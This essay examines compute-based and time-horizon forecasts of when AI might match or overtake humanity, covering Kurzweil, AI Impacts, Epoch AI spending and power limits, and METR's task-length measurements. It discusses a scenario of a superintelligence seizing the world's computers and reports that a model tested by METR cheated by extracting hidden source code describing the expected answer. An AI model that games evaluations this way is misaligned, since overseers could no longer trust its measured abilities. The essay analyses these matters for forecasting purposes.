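AI Impacts found it unclear why a singularity should happen when the new hardware is a billion times more powerful than humanity. The number might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should surely have happened. But on Kurzweil's figures, manufacturers would be adding the computing power of the human race every year from the early 2030s, and it is hard to see why that would leave society undisturbed for more than a decade. His reason, in AI Impacts' paraphrase, is that the events of the early 2030s don't yet correspond to a profound enough expansion of intelligence. That judgement about how much is enough could be right, but it doesn't follow from the growth curve.

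Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the multiple he picked, because nothing on the curve marks that year. If he had picked a million, the same growth would have put the singularity around 2040, and parity would have put it in the early 2030s. In 2001 he said that from a mathematical perspective "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite, however large they get. He placed the break in people's ability to follow what is going on.

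Kurzweil has since changed the multiple but kept the date. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him as saying that humans will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" in 2045. The publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives the same year but a millionfold enhancement. These figures may not measure the same thing as the hardware in the original argument. If they do, the threshold fell by ten doublings, which at any fixed rate of growth should have brought the date forward. Kurzweil may instead have come to expect slower growth and a smaller multiple by the same year, in which case he is holding the date fixed and adjusting the threshold to fit it.

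AI Impacts also pointed out that Kurzweil counts the hardware produced in a year, although he wants to compare all machine computing with all human computing, which requires counting the total stock of hardware. AI Impacts thought the two quantities were probably fairly similar in practice, and a short calculation supports this. If production doubles every year and nothing wears out, the stock is this year's output, plus half as much from last year, plus a quarter as much from the year before, and so on, which adds up to twice this year's output. Counting the stock would therefore bring the date forward by one doubling, or a year. Recent data give a smaller correction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the hardware in place at the end of the year was new. The stock was then one and a half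 times the year's additions, which brings the date forward by about four months when compute doubles every seven months.

A more serious gap concerns what the hardware can do. Kurzweil argued that machines would be better than brains because they have advantages such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity all the time. AI Impacts replied that having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall, just as a pocket calculator is more accurate than any accountant but can't do an accountant's job.

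Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and says that understanding the software of intelligence is even more critical. As in his reply to Hawking, he expected reverse-engineering of the brain to provide that understanding. He again cited exponential growth, saying that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were doubling about once a year, and that the ability to model the brain followed close behind. In the question-and-answer piece, he reported models of a couple of dozen brain regions and called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

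AI Impacts objected that this shows software developing fast in some sense without measuring it in years or comparing it with the hardware. A doubling time gives a date only when combined with the ratio of what is needed to what is available. Kurzweil gives that ratio for hardware but gives only a doubling time for understanding the brain. With yearly doubling, it would take ten years to get a thousand times more data and forty to get a trillion times more. Nobody knew which amount was closer to what was needed, or whether more data would bring understanding at all.

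The change Kurzweil dates to 2045 is also a merger between humans and their technology, rather than a defeat. In 2005 he called this merger "intimate" and foresaw tiny robots in the bloodstream and the brain extending what people can think. His 2001 essay does say that progress will "literally get out of our control", but he means that unenhanced humans won't be able to keep up, and he expects people to become vastly smarter as they merge with their machines. He thought the superhuman intelligences would appear as "transcendent servants" to those who stay purely biological, and that civilization would remain human. Anyone who wants to date a machine takeover to 2045 can use Kurzweil's hardware figures, but needs a separate argument that the machines and the people will be on different sides.

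### All the world's computers against all the world's brains

*Global computing capacity*, a later calculation by AI Impacts, compared the stock of hardware directly with human brains. The 2016 page is now marked as out of date, but it shows what the method yields when the author acknowledges the uncertainty.

The researchers estimated that the world spent between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on computing hardware in 2015. They assumed that this hardware lasted three years, and the cheapest cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, so all the hardware in use could provide up to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Their low estimate was 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, because Hilbert and López had already found about that much for 2007 in a detailed inventory of the world's technologies. For the brain, they used published estimates ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18.

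At the median estimate, turning every computer on earth into minds as efficient as human ones would have added between 200 and 1,500 people to a world population of more than seven billion. Under the most favourable combination of assumptions, it would have added 50 million, a little under 1% of the population.

To project this forward, AI Impacts used growth of 25% a year, the highest rate its own estimates allowed for the years since 2007. Its faster case used 86%, the growth rate of special-purpose chips up to 2007. Compute doubles every 3.1 years at the first rate and every 13 months at the second. With these inputs and the 2015 population, the formula gives the following dates for parity with humanity.

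| FLOP/s per brain | World hardware in 2015 (FLOP/s) | Growth per year | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 86% | 2024 |
| 3 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 25% | 2038 |
| 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 25% | 2085 |
| 10^18 | 2 × 10^20 | 25% | 2094 |
| 10^25 | 2 × 10^20 | 25% | 2166 |

The crossing could come after 2166 or never happen, because AI Impacts' estimates were also compatible with zero growth since 2007.

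Most of the spread between 2038 and 2166 comes from differing estimates of the brain's computing power. The largest estimate is more than 300 billion times the smallest, a gap of 38 doublings, which would take almost 120 years at 3.1 years each. The earliest date has already passed. Eight billion people at 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s each total 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, and the AI chips counted in January 2026 reached about a sixteenth of that. The count excludes ordinary computers and phones.

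In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Katja Grace (2016) of AI Impacts applied the same numbers to a classic takeover scenario, in which an emerging superintelligence steals most of the world's computers and runs its own software on them. How frightening this is depends on how much the superintelligence gains. With the median brain estimate, she calculated that the hardware of 2016 would have yielded only about as many extra minds as a company could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year in wages, which would have been remarkable but not overwhelming. On the assumptions she found most plausible, the hardware wouldn't run as many minds as there are people in the world even after fifty years of growth. She called these estimates "very sketchy and probably inaccurate", but said she strongly favoured sketchy projections over none.

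Her scenario also shows why the date of parity with human brains might matter less than it seems to. A thief that could run its software on far less hardware than a brain needs would gain much more, so that date wouldn't measure the danger.

With AI Impacts' hardware estimates and 25% annual growth, but a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s instead of the median, parity arrives between 2054 and 2063. The worked example uses the same brain figure and puts parity in 2031. The forecasts differ by at least 22 years because one assumes a doubling every 3.1 years and the other a doubling every 7 months. The starting points explain almost none of the difference, since the high estimate for 2015, growing at 25% a year, reaches 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s at the start of 2026, slightly more than the example's 10^22.

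## Is compute growing as assumed, and does capability grow with it?

The 2031 date in the worked example depends on installed compute doubling every 7 months for more than five years. Compute has grown about that fast since 2022, but most of the growth has come from buyers spending more, and they can't keep raising their spending at the same rate for long. Capability has risen along with compute, though the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps changing.

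### Several doubling times at once

People who say that AI compute doubles every few months may mean any of several quantities. The table combines Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, with the datasets behind it.

| Quantity | Since | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Training compute, notable models of all kinds | 2010 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
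| Installed compute, all AI chips | 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Compute per dollar | 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The first two rows measure the compute that goes into a single model, which is the steadiest of the trends. Epoch AI found that it grew about 4 times a year from 2010 to 2022, and a 2024 update with many more models found 4 to 5 times a year. A claim about all of humanity needs the third row. A forecaster who used the first row's doubling time of 5.2 months in the worked example would predict parity 17 months too early.

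Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips for quite a while, because even the largest run uses little of that supply. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. All the AI chips that existed in January 2026, running at full speed, could have done that in about nine hours. A single company's computing power can also grow faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's did so in 2024 and 2025, growing about fourfold a year.

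The 7-month doubling time for installed compute is an average since 2022 that includes one exceptional year. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the total compute of chips sold per quarter grew at a rate of about six times a year. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5 times a year, which means doubling about every nine months. Because most of the world's AI hardware is new, installed compute soon grows at the same rate as sales, so nine months is the better guide to the next few years.

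Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, though this covers only one supplier and one quarter's growth.

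These counts use the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications and include chips that have been sold but aren't running yet. Actual speed depends on memory, networking and software, and can differ greatly from the peak. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity in FLOP/s grew only 2.6-fold.

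### Where the growth comes from

Buyers get more compute when chips improve and when they spend more. To measure the first effect, Epoch AI divided the combined peak speed of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The rate was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

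Spending grew much faster than performance per dollar. In the same data, spending rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 16, or four doublings. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5, or about 1.3 doublings, so spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth, counted in doublings. The split is similar for training, where the compute used for frontier models has grown fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the main driver of this growth since 2018 has probably been the number of chips that developers put into a cluster.

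If buyers stopped raising their budgets, compute would eventually grow only as fast as chips improve, doubling every 1.7 years. The 9.6 doublings in the worked example would then take nearly 17 years instead of 5.6, and parity would move from 2031 to the early 2040s.

How long can budgets keep rising? Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Five more years at that rate give

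$725 billion × 1.77^5 ≈ $12.6 trillion in 2031.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so in 2031 four companies would be investing about a tenth of what the world produces today. Even if the world economy grows 5% a year until then, their investment would be 8% of world output. By 2035 they would be investing more than today's entire world output.

Even this would not be enough for the worked example. If compute per dollar grows 49% a year, spending must grow 2.2-fold a year for compute to double every 7 months (3.3-fold a year). At that rate, $725 billion becomes about $37 trillion in 2031, more than the United States economy produces in a year. The estimate is rough because those budgets also pay for buildings and ordinary servers. Still, unless chips improve much faster than they have so far, parity at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain will come later than 2031.

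Revenue from AI might pay for more hardware. Workers earn about half of world output, so a company whose systems could do much of their work might reasonably spend trillions of dollars on it. But then the growth of compute depends on the growth of capability, which the forecaster is trying to predict from compute.

For now the companies can still fund their growth, though no longer entirely from their own business. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Investment in computing infrastructure had doubled from 0.7% of US output to 1.4%, and five more doublings would take it to 45%. In August, Epoch AI examined how Anthropic funds its expansion and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Lenders and investors can probably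 fund another year or two of growth at this pace, but they cannot fund ten years of it.

### Power, chips, data and time

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a single training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-4's total, would be feasible by the end of the decade, given constraints on electricity, chip production, training data and the delays inside very large clusters. Power and chips were the tightest limits, and the developer would also need hundreds of billions of dollars. If the size of training runs keeps doubling every 5.2 months from Grok 4's total, it will reach this level in 2029. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI still expected the main trends to continue through 2030.

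There are already some signs that power is becoming a constraint. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that newer chips do about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest site in November was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the spring of 2028. That increase would mean a doubling time of about 16 months, compared with ten months so far.

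Planned sites suggest that growth in computing capacity will slow as well. xAI's Colossus 2, now the largest site, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, a doubling time of 11 months. Epoch AI lists no larger site before then. A project that Epoch AI hasn't found could still prevent the slowdown, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so work on it would have to be under way already.

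The worked example needs far more power than any of this. Its threshold is one H100's worth of compute for every person on earth, or eight billion H100 equivalents. The roughly 15 million that existed in January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If compute per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 each year, eight billion would draw about 800 gigawatts in late 2031, not counting cooling. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

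Chip manufacturing is a separate limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit), rather than the processors themselves. Such shortages are more likely to delay growth than to end it, because manufacturers can build new production lines.

Data looks less restrictive because the amount developers need grows only as the square root of training compute, as Epoch AI explains in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. Training compute is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, and developers get the best results when they increase the two at about the same rate. A run with 10,000 times the compute therefore needs 100 times the data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that low-quality internet text will support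 the trend until at least 2030 and possibly 2050, and developers can also use video or have models generate new text. However, some jobs depend on data that hardly exists. Robotics may be one of them, because what a robot learns in simulation often carries over badly to the real world.

Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Runs much longer than a year look unlikely under current conditions, since a rival who started later on better chips could overtake them. If runs stop lengthening and developers don't make up for it with more hardware, training compute will grow by a factor of roughly 3 a year instead of 5.

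### What more compute buys

The evidence that capability follows compute starts with scaling laws. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word of a text, over and over, and they measure its error with a number called the loss. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of the training compute C, provided that the developer increases model size and data to match:

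loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Reducing it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, which is nearly nine years of growth at 5 times a year. Other researchers have found different exponents, and later versions of the law add a floor that the loss can't go below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In all of them, equal gains require multiplied inputs, so exponential growth in compute has produced fairly steady progress.

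When Musk predicts "a million times more silicon intelligence", he treats intelligence as proportional to hardware. Under the scaling law, a model with a million times the compute makes half the error. His claim would be more defensible if he meant the number of copies, because a million times the hardware can run a million times as many copies of the same model, even if their abilities don't simply add up.

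The forecaster also has to connect loss to abilities, since a low loss isn't useful in itself. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study by Owen, which found that models' average scores on large, mixed collections of test questions rose smoothly and fairly predictably with scale. Individual abilities can still appear abruptly. For instance, when a number sequence follows a hidden rule, a model may get nearly everything wrong until it works out the rule, and then get everything right. Epoch AI argues that ability at most valuable work changes more gradually, because a scientist can reason about a subject slightly better or worse, and a job combines many skills whose separate jumps average out.

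That is a good argument about the economy as a whole, but it is less useful for predicting takeover, which might depend on a few abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or deceiving the people in charge. Those abilities could arrive much earlier or later than we would expect from the average.

### Better methods, counted as compute

Forecasters calculate the growth rate of effective compute by multiplying the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year and doubles about every three months.

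The 3 here is Epoch AI's central estimate, the 200% a year that upset Cotra's forecast. Other estimates differ a lot.

- In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5 times a year.
- The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5 to 10 times a year, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress*. This includes cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. With those taken out, they put algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year.
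- Scher (2025) looked at how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. His title gives the upper end of his results: *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

At 60 times a year, effective compute would double about every nine weeks. But this figure measures how much less compute developers need to match an existing result. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can train on text that the best models have written, and knows that the goal is reachable. The developer of this year's best model has neither advantage, so a sixtyfold saving on an old result doesn't mean that the leading developer can do what would otherwise have taken sixty times the compute. A forecast of when machines will pass people needs the rate at the frontier, and most of the lower estimates also measure savings on results that somebody has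 already achieved. Progress on a single test can also overstate progress in general, because some techniques that reduce the compute needed to train on one set of images are useless for anything else.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. Epoch AI notes that algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress in chess programs and in several kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, which would be an odd coincidence if algorithms improved through insight alone. Some methods may only start to work on fast hardware, or researchers may need a lot of compute to test ideas. Epoch AI calls this speculative, but Cunningham and colleagues agree that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and they write that limits on power, capital and the wider economy may soon slow that growth. If they are right,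 a chip shortage would slow both hardware and algorithmic progress, and a forecast that allowed only for slower hardware growth would still give too early a date.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly better at mathematics and programming, yet it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI publishes neither total, so this is an estimate from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025). GPT-4.5 was a very large model trained mainly to predict text. For GPT-5, OpenAI appears to have used a smaller model and put more of its effort into a later stage of training, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards the successful attempts. At the time, adding compute to that stage improved models more than adding it to text prediction. Epoch AI expected the reversal to be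 brief because OpenAI would soon scale up the later stage too.

The compute a model uses while running makes its training compute an even worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising as it took more steps, by a similar amount each time the compute it used was multiplied by the same factor. A trained model can therefore perform at several levels with no change in its training compute, depending on how much its user will pay for an answer.

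This also affects the worked example, since hardware with the speed of eight billion brains could run a huge number of quick, careless workers or far fewer slow, careful ones.

Lawmakers also use training compute thresholds, to decide which developers must meet extra safety and reporting duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set the threshold in their frontier model laws at 10^26. The training compute of leading models grows by that factor of ten in about 17 months. These thresholds don't mark the point where models become dangerous or predict when they will. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using them because compute is related to capability, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can check it. They want compute to serve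 as a first filter, with tests of the model itself deciding what safeguards it needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep overtaking older, larger ones, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. GPT-5 supports her point that compute is an unreliable way to rank individual models, but a filter that only selects models for closer examination can tolerate such errors better than a forecast can.

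### Is compute still the best single predictor?

Epoch AI's 2023 framework makes the fullest case that capability grows with compute. Nearly all the most impressive AI systems of the preceding decade used amounts of compute that nobody could have afforded in 1980. Researchers had often expected to need a theory of intelligence, but simple methods repeatedly started to work once computing was cheap enough. Data is the other obvious input, but developers need less extra data than extra compute. And if better algorithms come partly from having more compute, some of the progress credited to algorithms is also due to compute.

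*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) takes a similar but more guarded view. It argues that compute trends carry "genuine predictive signal" because they follow from hardware economics and the decisions of investors with money at stake. But it also finds that too few of the field's forecasts have come due to show how reliable its methods are, and it calls for independent critics to challenge the assumptions of compute-based models, as critics already do with climate and economic models.

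A sceptic can accept nearly all of the history and still doubt the conclusion. Since 2010, compute has grown together with research staff, budgets, data and know-how. Because they all grew at once, we can't tell from the record how much each contributed to progress. A forecaster could have predicted that progress about as well from company spending as from compute, and nearly as well from the date alone. GPT-5 is one of the few cases in which capability rose while training compute fell, and the improvement followed a change of method.

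Takeover forecasts also use the framework to support broader claims than Epoch AI makes for it. Epoch AI says that performance is likely to be predictable from compute "at least when predicting over short time horizons", and its argument that compute matters more than data applies mainly to work that people can do at a computer. It forecasts the automation of labour, and gives a 47% chance that this will transform the economy before 2043. It gives a less than 20% chance that a single AI system will suddenly become more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

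A slowdown in spending would best test whether capability depends on growth in compute. If budgets level off around 2030 and capability keeps rising at its old rate, much of the earlier progress came from something other than compute. If capability slows within a year or two of the hardware, Epoch AI was right about that dependence, and forecasters will have to postpone every date they calculated from the growth of the 2020s.

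## What do doubling times of capability measure, and how far can they be extended?

A forecaster who doubts that capability will keep following compute can measure capability directly and extend that trend. The usual choice is the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, which the non-profit research group METR measures for leading models. METR's doubling time is how long this length takes to double. Many people wrongly take it to mean that AI becomes twice as capable every few months.

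### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. It has five steps.

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, and takes an average of the successful times as the task's length. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original set they took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).
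2. The model attempts each task several times, and software scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve, and here it falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones: chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the task's length and β sets how steeply the curve falls.
4. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly a half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.
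5. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws the best straight line through the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an AI with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

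Horizons have grown greatly. The first five rows below come from the larger task set METR (2026) adopted in January, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
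| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to about a fifth (METR, 2026). The first five rows predate the correction.

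### Seven months, four months or three

The doubling time depends on which models METR includes and which tasks it gives them.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Tasks from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the doubling time that the 2025 paper gave as "seven months." The two columns agree there partly because METR reused the oldest models' scores instead of retesting them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a figure of about four months, which is close to the 131 days for models since 2023.

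The doubling time in the second row fell by a fifth when METR changed its tasks, although it tested mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

The table's columns show that the trend has sped up. The change may be lasting, in which case the 196-day figure is out of date, or it may be a temporary burst of progress from the new methods that arrived with o1 in late 2024. The trend since 2024 is the best guide to the next few months, but it rests on few models and less than two years of data. Extending it for five years assumes that it will continue for much longer than it has lasted so far.

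### Where the measurement runs out

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The January set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results provide little evidence for an upper bound on its time horizon. Its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower, a gap of 3.6 doublings, which would take almost 11 months at the fast rate and nearly two years at the slow one. The lower bound equals the central estimate for Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes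 that the apparent acceleration during those months might be real or a statistical artifact.

Cotra's forecasts show how this noise affects someone using the trend. In January 2026 she expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, which was higher than the long-run trend implied. By early March, when she was working at METR, she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours within a few weeks. She didn't take that estimate literally, but still thought she had underestimated progress.

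In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. METR's benchmark reached its ceiling in about 14 months.

Cheating also complicates the measurement. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting a cheat on a long task as a success raises the horizon, and counting it as a failure lowers it. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can change the result substantially.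 One can argue for either choice, since a model that extracts a hidden answer has shown a real skill, though not the one METR wanted to measure.

METR responded to these problems in November with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

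### Half the time, on tidy tasks

A model that fails half the time isn't much use for most purposes. METR also reports the horizon at 80% success, which is far shorter. According to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original tasks when it came out. The gap is nearly two and a half doublings. If the gap stays that wide, models will reach any given length at 80% success about seven months after they reach it at 50% if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or about 16 months after if it doubles every 196 days.

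The logistic curve gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

GPT-5's two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which the formula converts to a 99% horizon of roughly 30 seconds. This is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The estimate still shows how much a horizon depends on the chosen success rate, which matters here because a person or machine planning to seize power would presumably want better than 50% odds at each stage.

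Critics also object to the tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the problems but calls the premise flawed, because METR equates a task's difficulty with the time an expert needs. Computers can easily do some tasks that take people a long time, but struggle with others that people do quickly. METR can partly answer this objection because it excludes work that people could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. But this doesn't show that each doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty.

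In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people it timed were a small, unrepresentative group. Software can score every task automatically, no task involves working with or against anyone else, and a mistake does little harm in most of them. METR concedes most of this. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of software. The people it timed also started each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time.

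The gap between METR's tasks and real work need not affect the doubling time. If real work is always ten times harder, horizons on it will be a tenth as long but will double just as often, so they will reach any given length a few doublings later. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The critics' objection is more serious if the gap between tidy tasks and real ones is growing.

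Figures from inside OpenAI give some support to both sides. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success of its agents on real research tasks of two to four hours rises from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rises from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve through the midpoints of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This horizon doubles every five months, close to METR's pace, but is several times shorter than the horizons METR measured in February. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and only 16 in October. Two points are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, Naam similarly finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew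 much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening.

If he is right, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar on METR's own tasks, as METR states, but not on this work. A forecaster would then need a separate doubling time for reliable performance on messy tasks, and nobody has enough data to calculate one.

### From 16 hours to a working year

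The formula that turns a compute threshold into a date also works for task lengths. Suppose that in May 2026 leading models reached a horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR could then measure reliably. A working month of about 167 hours is log2(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4, doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is about 7.0 doublings away.

| Target | Doublings | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
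|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 30 months | 45 months |

Models would therefore complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate between March 2027 and March 2028, and year-long ones between January 2028 and February 2030. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported, from an interview with Kinniment, that METR expected month-long tasks by about 2030. Even the slow doubling time now gives an earlier date, because models have exceeded the earlier trend.

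It will be hard to check whether models can complete tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. METR would have to time people on such tasks, and one attempt would cost $300,000 at $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere for skilled work. Developers will also release several new models in the year the attempt takes. Few year-long projects are the work of one person, so it isn't obvious what METR would be timing.

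Nobody has shown that a time horizon of any length is enough for an AI to take over. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed half the time at writing programs that take an engineer a year. Engineers already have this ability, and it doesn't enable them to take over. Sarma and colleagues make the more modest argument that if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, planners who assumed that advanced AI was far off should revise that assumption.

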